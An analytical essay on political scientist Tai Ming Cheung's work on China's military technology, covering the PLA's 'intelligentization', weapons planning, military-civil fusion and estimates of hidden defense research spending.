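# Tai Ming Cheung on Chinese military AI and the PLA's "intelligentization"

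## Who Tai Ming Cheung is and how he explains Chinese military technology

Tai Ming Cheung is a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies how China organizes, pays for and builds its military technology. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party. PLA leaders want to achieve what they call "intelligentization", warfare in which artificial intelligence and related technologies play a central part. In studying this goal, Cheung asks who decides that the PLA needs a weapon and whether Chinese industry could have produced it without foreign help. He rarely discusses what an algorithm might do on a battlefield.

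Cheung came to the subject through journalism, reporting for the *Far Eastern Economic Review* from 1988 to 1993. He then worked as a political and business risk consultant and stayed in Asia until 2002. He holds a doctorate in war studies from King's College London. His first book examined the Chinese military's move into business in the 1990s, according to The Wire China's *Tai Ming Cheung on Xi Jinping's Militarization of China* (2025). He now teaches at UC San Diego's School of Global Policy and Strategy and helps run the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC), a research network that links the University of California's campuses with the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories. His 2025 reports list him as IGCC's director, but the institute's more recent profile, *Tai Ming Cheung*, lists him as co-director.

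When Cheung published *Keeping Up with the Jundui* (2019), a chapter on defense acquisition, he was leading the institute's Study of Innovation and Technology in China, a project on the country's effort to become a world-class science and technology power. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory helped pay for the project's briefs, including his *Rejuvenating the Chinese Defense Economy* (2011). The Minerva Initiative, the Pentagon's program for social science, partly funded his *How China's Defense Innovation System Is Advancing the Country's Military Technological Rise*. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington defense think tank, lists him as a non-resident fellow in *Tai Ming Cheung*. So the American defense establishment has funded some of his work and makes up a large part of his audience, and he keeps returning to the question of whether China can overtake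 the United States.

The subtitles of Cheung's two main books show how his view has changed, from "the struggle to build a modern defense economy" in *Fortifying China* (2009) to a "rise" in *Innovate to Dominate* (2022). According to IGCC's summary of the later book, Cheung judged that China's state-led model had been a winning formula so far, but that its hardest test was still to come.

Very little of this work is about AI itself, so readers have to infer Cheung's view of military AI from his argument about the Chinese state. In *The Decisive Decade* (2023), Cheung and Thomas Mahnken, who heads the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, compared the American and Chinese defense industries in four chapters, none of them on AI. Cheung's April 2026 talk in New Delhi was about defense innovation and industry in general, judging by the title in IDSA's *Prof Tai Ming Cheung Delivers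 Talk on 'Bigger, Stronger, Smarter'* (2026). The fullest passage on AI in these recent works fills about a page of Cheung's *Back to the Future* (2025), a fourteen-page brief on the militarization of China. His longer report that November, *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (2025), mentions AI mainly in lists of strategic technologies and does not include it among his examples of fields where China has begun to catch up with the United States.

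### Three stages of modernization

Cheung gave his plainest definitions of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization in written testimony for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies* (2023). Mechanization is industrial-age warfare, fought mostly by large, low-tech ground forces, and he put a large majority of PLA units in this category. Informatization means smaller, more mobile forces that are networked and set up for information warfare. Intelligentization (spelled "intelligenization" in the testimony) is future warfare in which emerging technologies play the central role, with more weight on autonomous and unmanned systems.

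The PLA is pursuing all three stages at once, so the word "stages" is slightly misleading. Its goal under the 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, was to speed up their integration. In *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State and its Strategic Implications*, Cheung described the longer timetable of Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, as three steps: mechanization by 2020, along with major progress on informatization; modernization "basically" complete by 2035; and a world-leading military by 2050. He thought the PLA had largely accomplished the first step. The stages don't fully match these steps, and his account gives no separate date for intelligentization.

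The breadth of the third definition matters more, because AI is only one of the five technologies Cheung lists, alongside quantum information, big data, cloud computing and the internet of things. A quantum communications link or a new military cloud would therefore count as progress toward intelligentization even if it used no machine learning. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from Georgetown University's CSET, defines the term similarly loosely, as the defense use of AI "and other advanced technologies". In the RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) tie the term more closely to AI, whose integration into operations and strategy they call increasingly central to the effort.

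Cheung seems to have moved closer to RAND's view. In the May 2025 brief, he described the intelligentized side of China's new combat capabilities as AI-related technologies, big data, unmanned combat systems and software that helps commanders make decisions. He no longer included quantum information, cloud computing or the internet of things. He did not comment on the change, and it may mean little, since he was explaining a different official slogan.

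### The techno-security state

Cheung calls China a "techno-security state", meaning a regime that puts innovation at its center and tries to maximize security. Such a state builds up its technological and military strength because its leaders see serious threats and because powerful groups at home support this. The Chinese version has four parts: a broad idea of national security, a national strategy for innovation, a program to strengthen the military, and a policy of fusing the civilian and defense economies.

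Cheung argued that Xi built it because he saw China's surroundings differently from his predecessors. This explanation is unusual because it does not rely on an external shock; in Cheung's view, those surroundings had not become radically worse in the early 2010s. The collapse of the Soviet Union haunted Xi, and he thought the worst dangers to the Party were internal, political and still emerging. He therefore ranked security at least as high as economic development, which had come first since Deng Xiaoping. American pressure, which grew from the second half of the 2010s, confirmed a decision Xi had already made.

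This is plausible but hard to test. The evidence for what Xi perceives is mostly his own statements, and a leader who wants a stronger security apparatus has a strong incentive to describe the world as dangerous. In *The Rise of the Chinese Techno-Security State*, Cheung warned that the long pandemic lockdown and abrupt crackdowns on big technology companies threatened to disrupt the project.

### From absorption to original innovation

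For most of its history, the Chinese arms industry advanced by what Cheung calls absorption. Engineers obtained a foreign system or the knowledge behind it, worked out how it functioned, improved on it and produced their own version. He told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that this had worked very well and had let China narrow the gap quickly. Absorption carries little risk and brings good results as long as foreign suppliers are willing to sell. It also meant that China's leaders preached self-reliance while their industry depended on imports, a combination that Cheung and Mahnken call "techno-nationalist dependence". The leaders handled this contradiction by making self-reliance the long-term goal and imports the immediate one.

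Original innovation starts from a country's own basic research. Cheung says China turned toward it because the country had become rich and skilled enough to try, and because its leaders came to fear that export controls would "strangle" them. He expected the shift to be a main driver of Chinese weapons development for the next ten to fifteen years. In the November 2025 report, he described a two-pronged system in which China pursues original research while continuing to absorb foreign technology, and he thought the original research would need at least one or two more decades to produce results.

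His figures fit that caution. China spent 2.6 percent of its GDP on research and development in 2023, against 3.45 percent in the United States. It built 33 big science facilities between 1960 and 2010. He put the total at about 75 by the end of 2025, but only a handful are world-class. In 2018 a newspaper close to the science ministry listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies that foreigners controlled, and Chinese media reported that 14 were left by 2023.

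That last number is weaker evidence than it looks, because Chinese outlets were assessing their own country's work. A country can also remove a chokepoint by copying the foreign product well, which is absorption, so the list measures dependence but provides little evidence of originality. The gaps that Chinese assessors expected to persist to 2030 included integrated circuits, the hardware on which AI runs.

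### SAMI 1.0 and SAMI 2.0

Cheung summarizes the whole system with the acronym SAMI, which now stands for "Strong Authoritarian Mobilization and Original Innovation". He distinguishes two versions.

| Feature | SAMI 1.0, 1950s to early 2010s | SAMI 2.0, under Xi |
|---|---|---|
| S | Selectivity: scarce money goes to a few projects vital to security | Strength: China builds power in many fields, aiming to be a strong science and technology nation by 2035 |
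| A | Authoritarian control: Party leaders run strategic projects through the Central Special Commission, founded in 1962 | Authoritarian control: high-level commissions steer a far larger and more commercial system |
| M | Mobilization: the state commandeers people and materials on a war footing | Mobilization: the state combines its own resources with market money and builds consortia around large companies |
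| I | Imitation in most fields, original work on strategic weapons | Original innovation alongside continued absorption |

The model for the first version was "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Maoist program to build nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. China was poor and its scientific base was rudimentary, and the Party concentrated on deterrence and neglected nearly everything else. Today two dozen central consortia work on subjects as different as industrial software, computing networks and carbon capture. Cheung took the weapons shown at Beijing's September 2025 parade as proof that the change had reached every branch of the arms industry.

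Some of the contrast is less sharp than the acronym makes it look. Selectivity was already fading before Xi. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the leadership started numerous advanced weapons programs under what became the 995 program. Mao's weapons scientists were also doing original work long before it became a national slogan, because they could not get foreign technology, but China produced few of the strategic weapons they designed. The new element under Xi seems to be the attempt to do original work across many fields and then manufacture the results in quantity.

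The state has also changed how it mobilizes research. In the industrial era it usually gave a core technology to a single organization. Chinese analysts whom Cheung cites argue that quantum technology and machine learning span too many disciplines for that, so the new system lets teams from different industries compete for the work. Their example is the Chang'e 4 lunar mission, which accepted research bids from outside the aerospace industry.

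Xi's government designed SAMI 2.0 expecting China to keep its access to Western technology in a peaceful, globalized world. By the mid-2020s, it was planning for the loss of that access and for a likely regional war.

It is unclear whether the model can cover so broad an effort. Cheung and Mahnken wrote in 2023 that central, top-down coordination can handle only a few high-priority projects, and that its designers intended this limit. Two years later, Cheung was describing an effort across almost all advanced technology. He does not reconcile the two, although the consortia and market money look like an attempt to address the problem. AI is an awkward case for the model because it has uses in every service and most industries, while a bomb program has one product and an obvious end point.

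### How he works, and what he cannot see

Cheung builds these arguments mostly from Chinese-language material, including Party speeches, five-year plans, *People's Daily*, the *Liberation Army Daily*, PLA textbooks and the official biography of General Zhang Wannian. Much of the skill lies in noticing revealing details in obscure publications. For example, in his testimony on weapons planning to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, he outlined a planning system whose central documents he cannot read. He learned from a PLA textbook from 2000 that equipment plans must rest on a long-term equipment strategy. A 2011 article in a military journal placed that strategy below the Military Strategic Guidelines, China's national military strategy. In December 2015, when the PLA's armaments department was about to disappear in a reorganization, its trade newspaper ran a farewell piece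 disclosing for the first time that planners worked with a twenty-year strategy, a ten-year outline and three five-year plans.

The PLA classifies the guidelines, the equipment strategy and the construction plans that follow from it. Cheung wrote that any study of the guidelines has only "circumstantial openly available information" to go on, and he often uses words like "likely" and "almost certainly" when he describes who sits on a committee or how a plan comes together. When asked what share of defense spending goes to research and development, he told the commission that nobody outside knows and offered a "best guess" that it resembles the American share.

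Official texts are good evidence of what China's leaders want but much poorer evidence of what the PLA has, and Cheung's best work checks one against the other. He traced four major programs, including the J-20 fighter and the Y-20 transport, and found that they took between 11 and 18 years to go from idea to service, as Cheung and Mahnken report. Some people had claimed that China could do this in under seven years. This kind of check works for aircraft and ships, because outsiders can see when they first fly or enter service, but mostly not for military software.

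## What Chinese plans and military writings say about AI

### From a perceived threat to a weapons program

According to Cheung, the leadership's fears shape China's weapons through the Military Strategic Guidelines, which define the war the PLA should prepare for. The Central Military Commission (CMC), through which Xi commands the PLA, oversees the drafting. Cheung told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2023 that the drafters make four decisions that matter for weapons. They choose a strategic opponent, which some internal PLA writings suggest has been the United States since the 2000s. They choose a single "main strategic direction", the place where the PLA most needs to be ready to fight, which has been Taiwan since the early 1990s. They judge what form a future war will take, and then set broad priorities for building up the force.

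Officials at the CMC's Equipment Development Department work from these decisions when they write the national Weapons and Equipment Development Strategy, and the services have their own versions. The officials compare the likely character of future war and trends in foreign military technology with what China can afford and manufacture. The national strategy appears to be the twenty-year strategy from the 2015 farewell article. The ten-year outline and the five-year construction plans sit below it, and planners draw them up on the same calendar as China's national five-year plans. Funding depends on the five-year plans, so Cheung assumes that rival organizations fight hard over their contents.

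The commission asked Cheung to illustrate the process with an example if he could, but he did not, so the example here is hypothetical. Suppose the PLA wants a long-range drone that uses AI to pick out warships among the civilian traffic around Taiwan. The guidelines would state that in a war over Taiwan, the PLA would need to find American ships early and far from the coast. The equipment strategy, which covers the next twenty years, would note that unmanned aircraft and image recognition are both improving and call for drones that need fewer human operators. The ten-year outline would give the drone a place among competing projects, and a five-year construction plan would fund the first model.

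Christian Curriden, a RAND analyst who testified alongside Cheung, described what happens next. Engineers do a feasibility study, design the project, develop it in full and build prototypes. PLA test units then try the prototypes and may change the design before batch production begins. For a large platform, the process generally takes ten to fifteen years. If the imaginary drone was funded in 2021, the PLA would have it in quantity between 2031 and 2036.

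That schedule suits an airframe but is too slow for the AI inside it, since an image-recognition model chosen during the feasibility study would be outdated by the time the aircraft entered service. Curriden warned that his timeline might not apply to software or upgrades. He also noted that Chinese developers tend to start on the next variant as soon as they finish the last. AI is therefore more likely to reach the PLA as an upgrade to an existing drone.

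### The 2017 AI plan

In July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set goals for three dates. Most of the text, available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), concerns research, industry and public services, including smart orchards and court records.

| Target year | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
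|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | China keeps step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some Chinese technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | China leads in theory, technology and applications, and is the world's main center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

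Defense appears in the 2025 and 2030 goals only in lists of fields where China should use AI, alongside others such as medicine and farming. The main military provisions are in a single paragraph, one of six "focus tasks". The State Council wanted universities, companies, research institutes and the arms industry to be in regular contact, and technology to move both ways between the civilian and military sectors. It wanted AI to support command and decision-making, wargaming and defense equipment. It also wanted civilian researchers to join major defense projects, and the two sectors to share standards and research facilities.

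The paragraph gives no budget or deadline and names no weapon, so nobody could say whether China had met the military goals, whereas officials could check the industrial goals against a figure in yuan. The drafters were more precise about weaknesses, admitting that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. This is close to Cheung's own view that China had advanced by absorbing foreign technology.

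Cheung says little about this plan. *China's Rise as a Global Military Technological Power* (Cheung 2018), which appeared seven months after the plan, names several new technology plans, including Made in China 2025 and Internet Plus, but omits this one. *The Cult of Innovation and the Transformation of Chinese Military Power*, a longer paper from about the same time, also omits it. That paper instead discusses a 2017 science plan for military-civil fusion, the policy of sharing technology, money and people between the civilian and defense economies. The science plan lists AI first among eight research fields, ahead of biotechnology and quantum technology. A review of Cheung's *Innovate to Dominate* from the Nepalese think tank NIICE mentions AI as one of the critical technologies in which China hopes to close the gap. The reviewer connects this hope to the Innovation-Driven Development Strategy,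 a thirty-year program from 2016, and not to the AI plan.

Cheung's choice to discuss the military-civil fusion plan is defensible. Officials in Tianjin were carrying out both that plan and the AI plan when they wrote a local program for 2018 to 2020, which CSET translated as the *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology*. But Cheung does not cover the AI plan, in which China's government set its national ambitions for AI.

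### The five-year plans and the 2027 goal

Cheung pays closer attention to AI in the 14th Five-Year Plan. The plan calls for the PLA to integrate its three stages of modernization faster, and it lists AI among seven fields for joint military and civilian development. It no longer uses the phrase "military-civil fusion" but keeps the aim.

The plan also included a 2027 deadline, timed to the PLA's hundredth anniversary. The Party leadership had disclosed this goal in late 2020 without explaining what the PLA had to achieve by then. In his May 2025 brief, Cheung interpreted the goal as an order to bring forward key parts of a timetable that had run to 2035, and he treated it as important evidence that China was militarizing. He thought the leadership had been deliberately vague about what the goal required.

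At the Party Congress in October 2022, Xi called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligentized combat capabilities". In Cheung's summary, this is one of eight sets of tasks, along with strategic deterrence, joint command, logistics and reserve forces. Xi set no numerical targets for it, so outsiders can't tell whether the PLA is on schedule. Curriden's timelines suggest that a large new platform started under the 14th plan would normally arrive well after 2027, so any AI ready by that year should mostly be in programs that began in the 2010s or in software added to existing equipment.

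The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, began after Cheung wrote that brief. Its best-known AI program is "AI Plus", a civilian drive to spread AI through the whole economy. According to Chan (2026), in *AI Plus is blueprint for inclusive intelligent economy*, an enthusiastic article for *China Daily*'s Hong Kong edition, a senior planning official singled out the program as particularly transformative. The program is not in itself evidence of any military priority, but it could help the PLA indirectly. Wang and colleagues note that Chinese factories already use AI to manage their inventories, and they expect the PLA to borrow the technology for its own supplies.

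### Preparing for informatized wars

These plans fit awkwardly with the strategy above them. The latest Military Strategic Guidelines that Cheung describes, from 2019, direct the PLA to prepare for "informatized local wars", meaning limited conflicts on China's periphery. The previous version had the same focus. If the guidelines define the war the PLA should prepare for and everything else follows from them, it is odd that the five-year plan and Xi's speech put so much weight on the next stage, intelligentization.

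Timing may explain part of the difference between the documents. Cheung says the PLA became more pessimistic about its surroundings shortly after it finished the 2019 guidelines, and the order to speed up came after that. He uses the contrast to show when the pace changed and does not apply it to AI. The documents also serve different purposes. Commanders need guidelines for a war they might have to fight with their existing forces, while equipment planners have to think about the 2030s and 2040s.

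The conflict may also be smaller than the vocabulary suggests. Wang and colleagues describe intelligentization as building on informatization, because once modern weapons and sensors produce more data than people can handle, the PLA needs AI to manage it. On that reading, an officer who uses AI to sort radar tracks is fighting an informatized war better. Analysts at INDSR, a Taiwanese defense institute, judge that the PLA "might shift" toward winning intelligentized wars as Chinese AI advances, though China cannot overcome the American lead in military AI in the short term. The 2019 wording is decent evidence that the PLA had not yet reorganized its whole strategy around AI, but the PLA could have revised a classified document since then without telling anyone.

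### Two close readings of PLA writing

Koichiro Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) surveys every article on military theory that the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese armed forces' official newspaper, printed in 2023. Of about 370 articles, Takagi, a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, found 132 on the military use of AI. The most common application was helping commanders make decisions, with 40 articles, followed by unmanned weapons with 27. Another 14 were about "cognitive domain operations", or influencing what people believe and feel, and 10 were about understanding the battlefield.

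Some of these authors were very optimistic. They expected commanders to begin by asking a language model about similar wars in history. Later the model would write reconnaissance and firing plans, and eventually AI would dominate the whole process from planning to combat. They noted that AI had outscored 90 percent of candidates on the American bar exam, and argued that it might soon surpass most commanders. This is not strong evidence, because the bar exam doesn't test how well someone can make decisions while an enemy is trying to deceive them.

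Takagi concluded that PLA authors understood AI's limits but were counting on it anyway, because they thought it would create new forms of war in which the old problems no longer mattered. They compared those problems, for example, to the horse manure of early twentieth-century London, which seemed insoluble until cars replaced horses. Takagi left open whether the PLA would turn out to resemble the air power theorists of the 1920s, who wrongly thought bombing alone could win wars, or Germany, which designed a new kind of war around the tank and overran France even though France had more and better tanks.

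Takagi's count is good evidence of what the leadership wanted officers to think about, but weaker evidence of what they thought. Xi had used the word "intelligentization" three times in his Congress speech the year before, so contributors to a military newspaper had strong reason to write about it in 2023. Takagi also has no earlier year for comparison, so he cannot show that interest was rising.

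Wang and colleagues reviewed more technical material, consisting of over 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025. They drew on 16 journals in which PLA researchers often publish. Most of the research was about "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. PLA scientists were working on ways to recognize radar jamming, track ships, guide missiles and tell whether an approaching drone was a scout, an attacker or a decoy. Many others studied how drones in a swarm could keep formation and divide up targets. Far fewer studies were about logistics.

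The interest in kill chains fits Cheung's account of a planning system that starts from an opponent. According to CNA (2026), an American research organization, Chinese analysts describe the capabilities they want by comparing them with American ones and imply that China must complete its kill chain faster than the United States can.

RAND's method also has problems, because the researchers found their journals by following one source to the next, sometimes had only an abstract to read, and could not tell which articles mattered. Several of the journals cover computing or automation in general, so a paper in them on a topic such as path planning for drones may never lead to a weapon.

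### What PLA authors worry about

PLA authors often write about AI's weaknesses, and did so before ChatGPT made the subject popular. CSET's study of the obstacles to Chinese military AI drew on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022.

Chinese military writings repeatedly raise problems with data. Companies can train image recognizers on huge numbers of labeled photographs, but the writers Takagi surveyed pointed out that reconnaissance reports and intercepted messages arrive without labels. The enemy also deliberately mixes in false information. Wang and colleagues found similar complaints that underwater sensors are limited and datasets few, and that air combat lacks realistic examples. PLA researchers propose collecting more data, standardizing measurements and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples. They also want to generate synthetic data, which will help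 only as far as the simulations resemble a real war.

PLA writers also worry about AI malfunctioning. They warn of hallucinations, hidden backdoors and "information cocoons", in which a commander stops considering anything the system has not suggested. Some fear that AI will make mistakes so unlike human ones that users will not notice them. A few of the complaints are out of date. Writers in 2023 were judging early versions of ChatGPT, which they said gave random answers on military matters outside the training data. Newer models have improved on that, but even a better model can go wrong if the enemy feeds it convincing false signals.

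The officers using the AI are another concern. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argued that AI cannot take responsibility for an action, so users have to know its limits and ask it sensible questions. Some officers would find this hard. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Wang and colleagues think the PLA may use more advanced AI to make up for such failings, but an officer who cannot judge a situation would also have trouble noticing errors in the AI's assessment of it.

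The two surveys disagree about loss of control. Takagi found authors who feared that unmanned weapons might escape their operators, strike first by accident or escalate a crisis faster than politicians could react. Some wanted a human to stay in the loop. Wang and colleagues found little about uncontrolled AI or escalation and called these possible blind spots. The choice of sources probably explains much of the difference, since essays on the theory of war are more likely to discuss runaway weapons than engineering papers on missile guidance are. But RAND also read *PLA Daily* articles, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Its researchers say the PLA may discuss these risks only in classified journals.

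One of RAND's own examples suggests that the fear had not gone away. Scholars at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for "an individual hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. They presented escalation as a danger from the United States, which is much safer for a PLA author to write than that China's own weapons might start a war.

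### From priorities to capabilities

The plans and articles are strong evidence that AI is a priority. Chinese leaders have returned to it since 2017 in documents with different drafters and purposes, and PLA scientists are doing detailed research on it. The evidence that troops are using it is more mixed. Wang and colleagues found that PLA publications discussed faster combat decisions and cooperating AI systems only as concepts, with no concrete applications. In logistics, they found reports from army, navy and air force units that were already using AI to help run their warehouses.

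Chinese media rarely cover weapons or tactics in as much depth as military logistics, so secrecy may partly explain why the PLA's AI appears to be mostly in logistics. In January 2026, after the period that RAND surveyed, state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. This is better evidence than a journal article, but it describes a test rather than a weapon in service, and the broadcaster had no reason to show failures.

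Wang and colleagues suggest watching PLA exercises and the arrival of new unmanned systems. They reason that an army short of real-world data has to collect it, and that foreigners will be able to see some of that collection.

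## The organizations, money and civilian technology behind military AI

### Who does what

The plans and journals don't show which office would start an AI project, pay for it or buy the result. Cheung has studied those offices closely, but he describes a system for developing weapons in general, and in his account no single body runs military AI.

In his 2023 testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Cheung named four organizations as the most important in deciding what the PLA will be able to do. Beijing had announced another, the Central Science and Technology Commission, weeks before the hearing.

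| Organization | Where it sits | Its job, according to Cheung |
|---|---|---|
| 995 Leading Small Group | Central Military Commission (CMC) | Oversees major weapons programs, especially strategic deterrents |
| CMC Science and Technology Commission | CMC | Manages defense research and promotes homegrown innovation and work with civilians |
| CMC Equipment Development Department | CMC | Develops, tests and buys weapons |
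| State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) | Industry ministry | Manages the state's defense industry |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Communist Party | Oversees mainly civilian strategic science |

Xi heads the 995 group, which China's leaders created after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Its programs have included anti-ship ballistic missiles, hypersonic weapons and stealth fighters. Cheung told the commission that Xi has to be very selective and concentrates on strategic capabilities, while the services fight each other over resources for conventional equipment. Software that sorts radar tracks for the navy would seem to count as conventional equipment, unless it were part of a strategic missile program.

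The CMC Science and Technology Commission seems better suited to AI work. Cheung noted that people compare it to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky early research, but he gave no example of an AI project the commission had backed. Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security, who testified on the same panel, said the commission had set up a unit in Shenzhen to work with technology companies on short timelines, much as the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit does.

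The Equipment Development Department is the customer, and SASTIND oversees the manufacturers, most of which are state-owned conglomerates with near-monopolies in their fields. Christian Curriden, the RAND analyst on the panel, said that civilian firms had begun to compete to supply components and services but seldom competed to build whole weapons. An AI company would therefore normally sell to a conglomerate or provide a service to the PLA. Drones are an exception, because private companies seem to be licensed as lead contractors.

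Little is publicly known about what the Central Science and Technology Commission has done for AI. In his November 2025 report, Cheung identified the commission's director as Ding Xuexiang, a Politburo Standing Committee member who was Xi's chief of staff for ten years. The science ministry serves as the commission's secretariat. In 2024 the science minister said the new arrangements had sped up work on AI, quantum technology and other fields, but he almost certainly runs the commission's general office, which would make this praise of his own work. He also said the commission had approved several major national projects, but the only one announced publicly was about mineral resources deep underground.

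Cheung says little about the Academy of Military Sciences or the National University of Defense Technology, two PLA research institutions that come up often in discussions of Chinese military AI. He named the academy as a likely participant in drafting the PLA's five-year plans. Kania told the commission that the academy had been remade to concentrate on science as well as strategy, and that some of its leaders were experts in supercomputing and AI. Cheung's testimony and his papers on civil-military integration don't discuss AI research at the university. Information about the drone swarm tests there comes from Chinese state television.

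### From military-civil fusion to national strategic integration

Chinese leaders promoted military-civil fusion openly when they launched it in the mid-2010s. As Cheung recounted in *National Strategic Integration* (2023), they issued numerous policy documents, hosted trade fairs and encouraged scholars to study it. Western governments came to see the policy as a way to turn civilian technology into weapons, and in 2019 the Chinese authorities censored the term but kept working on the integration.

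Xi had already raised the idea of "Integrated National Strategic Systems and Capabilities" in 2017, which Cheung shortens to national strategic integration and calls "bigger, bolder, and broader" than fusion. Fusion shares resources between the civilian and defense economies, while integration is supposed to join their planning at the highest level, including for supply chains, strategic reserves and infrastructure. Under fusion, for example, the PLA might buy a company's image-recognition software. Under integration, officials might also consider the PLA's needs when deciding where to build the company's data center, and arrange for the PLA to use it in a war.

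Cheung lists AI with semiconductors and quantum information among the most obvious candidates for integration. He expects the Central Science and Technology Commission to handle the civilian side. The 995 group, the CMC Science and Technology Commission and the Party's commission for military-civil fusion would handle the military side. Dividing responsibility for the same technology among four bodies could easily slow progress.

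In March 2024, Xi told military delegates to China's legislature to plan and carry out major "intelligentized technology projects", which Cheung says include AI, robotics and automation. Cheung thinks these projects will be harder for the arms industry than new ships or spacecraft. Shipbuilders and missile makers already have much of the expertise needed for sea and space projects, whereas AI requires "truly new industrial capabilities".

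This is also why he pays attention to the cross-industry teams of SAMI 2.0, which Chinese analysts consider necessary for AI. For example, a drone that recognizes ships needs an airframe, sensors, chips, training images and people who can train a model, and a traditional aircraft institute is unlikely to be good at all of these.

The state has responded with innovation consortia, usually led by a large state-owned company, with universities and private firms as members. None of the national consortia Cheung names is specifically for AI models. He makes a reasonable case that military AI needs mixed teams, but he doesn't identify a team that has built any.

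Cheung acknowledges that integration is "opaque". His best measure of its importance is how often five major Chinese media and defense outlets mentioned the official phrase. Mentions averaged under 20 a year from 2017 to 2021 but reached 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi discussed integration with military delegates. Cheung took the jump as a signal that the policy was ready to be carried out, and he attributed the shortage of official documents to secrecy rather than a lack of interest. Both interpretations may be right, but if publicity and silence are both evidence that the policy matters, it is hard to know what evidence would show that it doesn't.

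Cheung has also become more cautious about the progress of integration. In October 2023, he thought the system for leading and carrying it out was largely in place. By May 2025, he called it a "black box" and "still in its infancy". The committees may exist but not have done much yet. He does not name an AI system that the PLA gained through integration.

### Estimating the research budget

China does not publish what it spends on defense research and development. The official defense budget covers personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Most research money is outside that budget and goes to SASTIND, special programs such as 995, and subsidies for arms manufacturers. In his written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Cheung tried to estimate defense research spending from what was missing in the civilian accounts.

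Cheung started with a study by Sun Yutao and Cong Cao of central government science spending in 2011. They had data from 71 central agencies, which accounted for 44 percent of the total. Eight agencies connected to national security had disclosed nothing. These included the defense ministry (standing in for the PLA), SASTIND, the Ministry of State Security, and the space and atomic energy agencies. Cheung inferred that the eight had spent the other 56 percent, or about 110 billion yuan ($17 billion). That is equal to 18 percent of the official defense budget that year, which was 601 billion yuan.

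Not all of the 110 billion yuan went to the military, so Cheung lowered the percentage to "around the mid-10s". He did not show how, but 15 percent would mean that about four-fifths of the undisclosed money paid for defense R&D. That seems a reasonable guess, but the accounts don't support it over, say, two-thirds. The space and atomic energy agencies also do civilian work, and some of the "science and technology" spending may not have been R&D.

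The bigger problem is that Cheung's 18 percent figure divides research spending by a defense budget that excludes most of it. Calculating a true share requires adding the research money to the total, and using other estimates of Chinese military spending would lower the share further. In his May 2025 brief, Cheung put Western estimates at 25 to 40 percent above the official figure, while models surveyed by the Pentagon in 2024 went as high as 90 percent above it. Applying those recent margins to 2011 is crude, but it shows roughly how much the answer depends on the method.

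| Assumption about 2011 | Defense R&D as a percentage |
|---|---|
| All the undisclosed money was defense R&D, compared with the official budget | 18 |
| Four-fifths of it was | 15 |
| Half of it was | 9 |
| All of it was, and the total includes both the budget and the R&D | 15 |
| All of it was, and true military spending was 40 percent above the official budget | 13 |
| All of it was, and true military spending was 90 percent above the official budget | 10 |

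Including other omitted funding would raise the estimate. Cheung told the commission that arms companies had been raising money on China's capital markets since the early 2010s, by listing assets on the stock exchange and using government-backed investment funds. He put the money from these two sources at 20 to 25 percent of the official defense budget. It pays for both research and production, and he did not say how much goes to each. If half went to research, it would add 10 to 12.5 percentage points to his estimate and bring it to at least 25 percent. The 2011 accounts of government agencies would not include most of this money.

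Those accounts were also twelve years old when Cheung presented his figure. They come from the year before Xi took power, several years before he reorganized the PLA's research bodies. The official defense budget has more than doubled in dollar terms since the year of the accounts, and research spending may have grown faster or slower.

His comparison with the United States is even less precise. He wrote that the Chinese percentage "would be a little higher" than the Pentagon's, but in his spoken remarks at the same hearing he called the two "sort of similar". He gave no American number either time, and his estimate is too rough to distinguish "similar" from "a little higher". The Pentagon also pays for its research from its own budget, whereas China mostly does not. Cheung later told a commissioner that comparing the two countries' defense budgets was "apples and oranges".

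The estimate is still useful evidence that China was spending tens of billions of yuan a year on defense research that it didn't report. I would not use it to decide which country devotes more of its military spending to research, and it contains no figure for AI.

Cheung also offers a broader measure, the "techno-security burden", which includes organizations outside the military that contribute to national security. He put it at 5 to 6 percent of GDP in China in 2022, compared with 6 to 7 percent in the United States. This measure avoids some of the problems with using the defense budget, but the result depends on which organizations he counts.

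### Whether civilian AI reaches the PLA

Much of the money behind Chinese AI is commercial, so the PLA's own research budget would matter less if the PLA could use what companies have already built. Cheung has doubts about how well the defense system does this. He told the commission that people in the Chinese defense sector estimate that 10 to 15 percent of their research leads to usable products, compared with 60 to 70 percent in advanced industrial countries. He called the figures questionable but described the problem as one of the system's "big Achilles heels".

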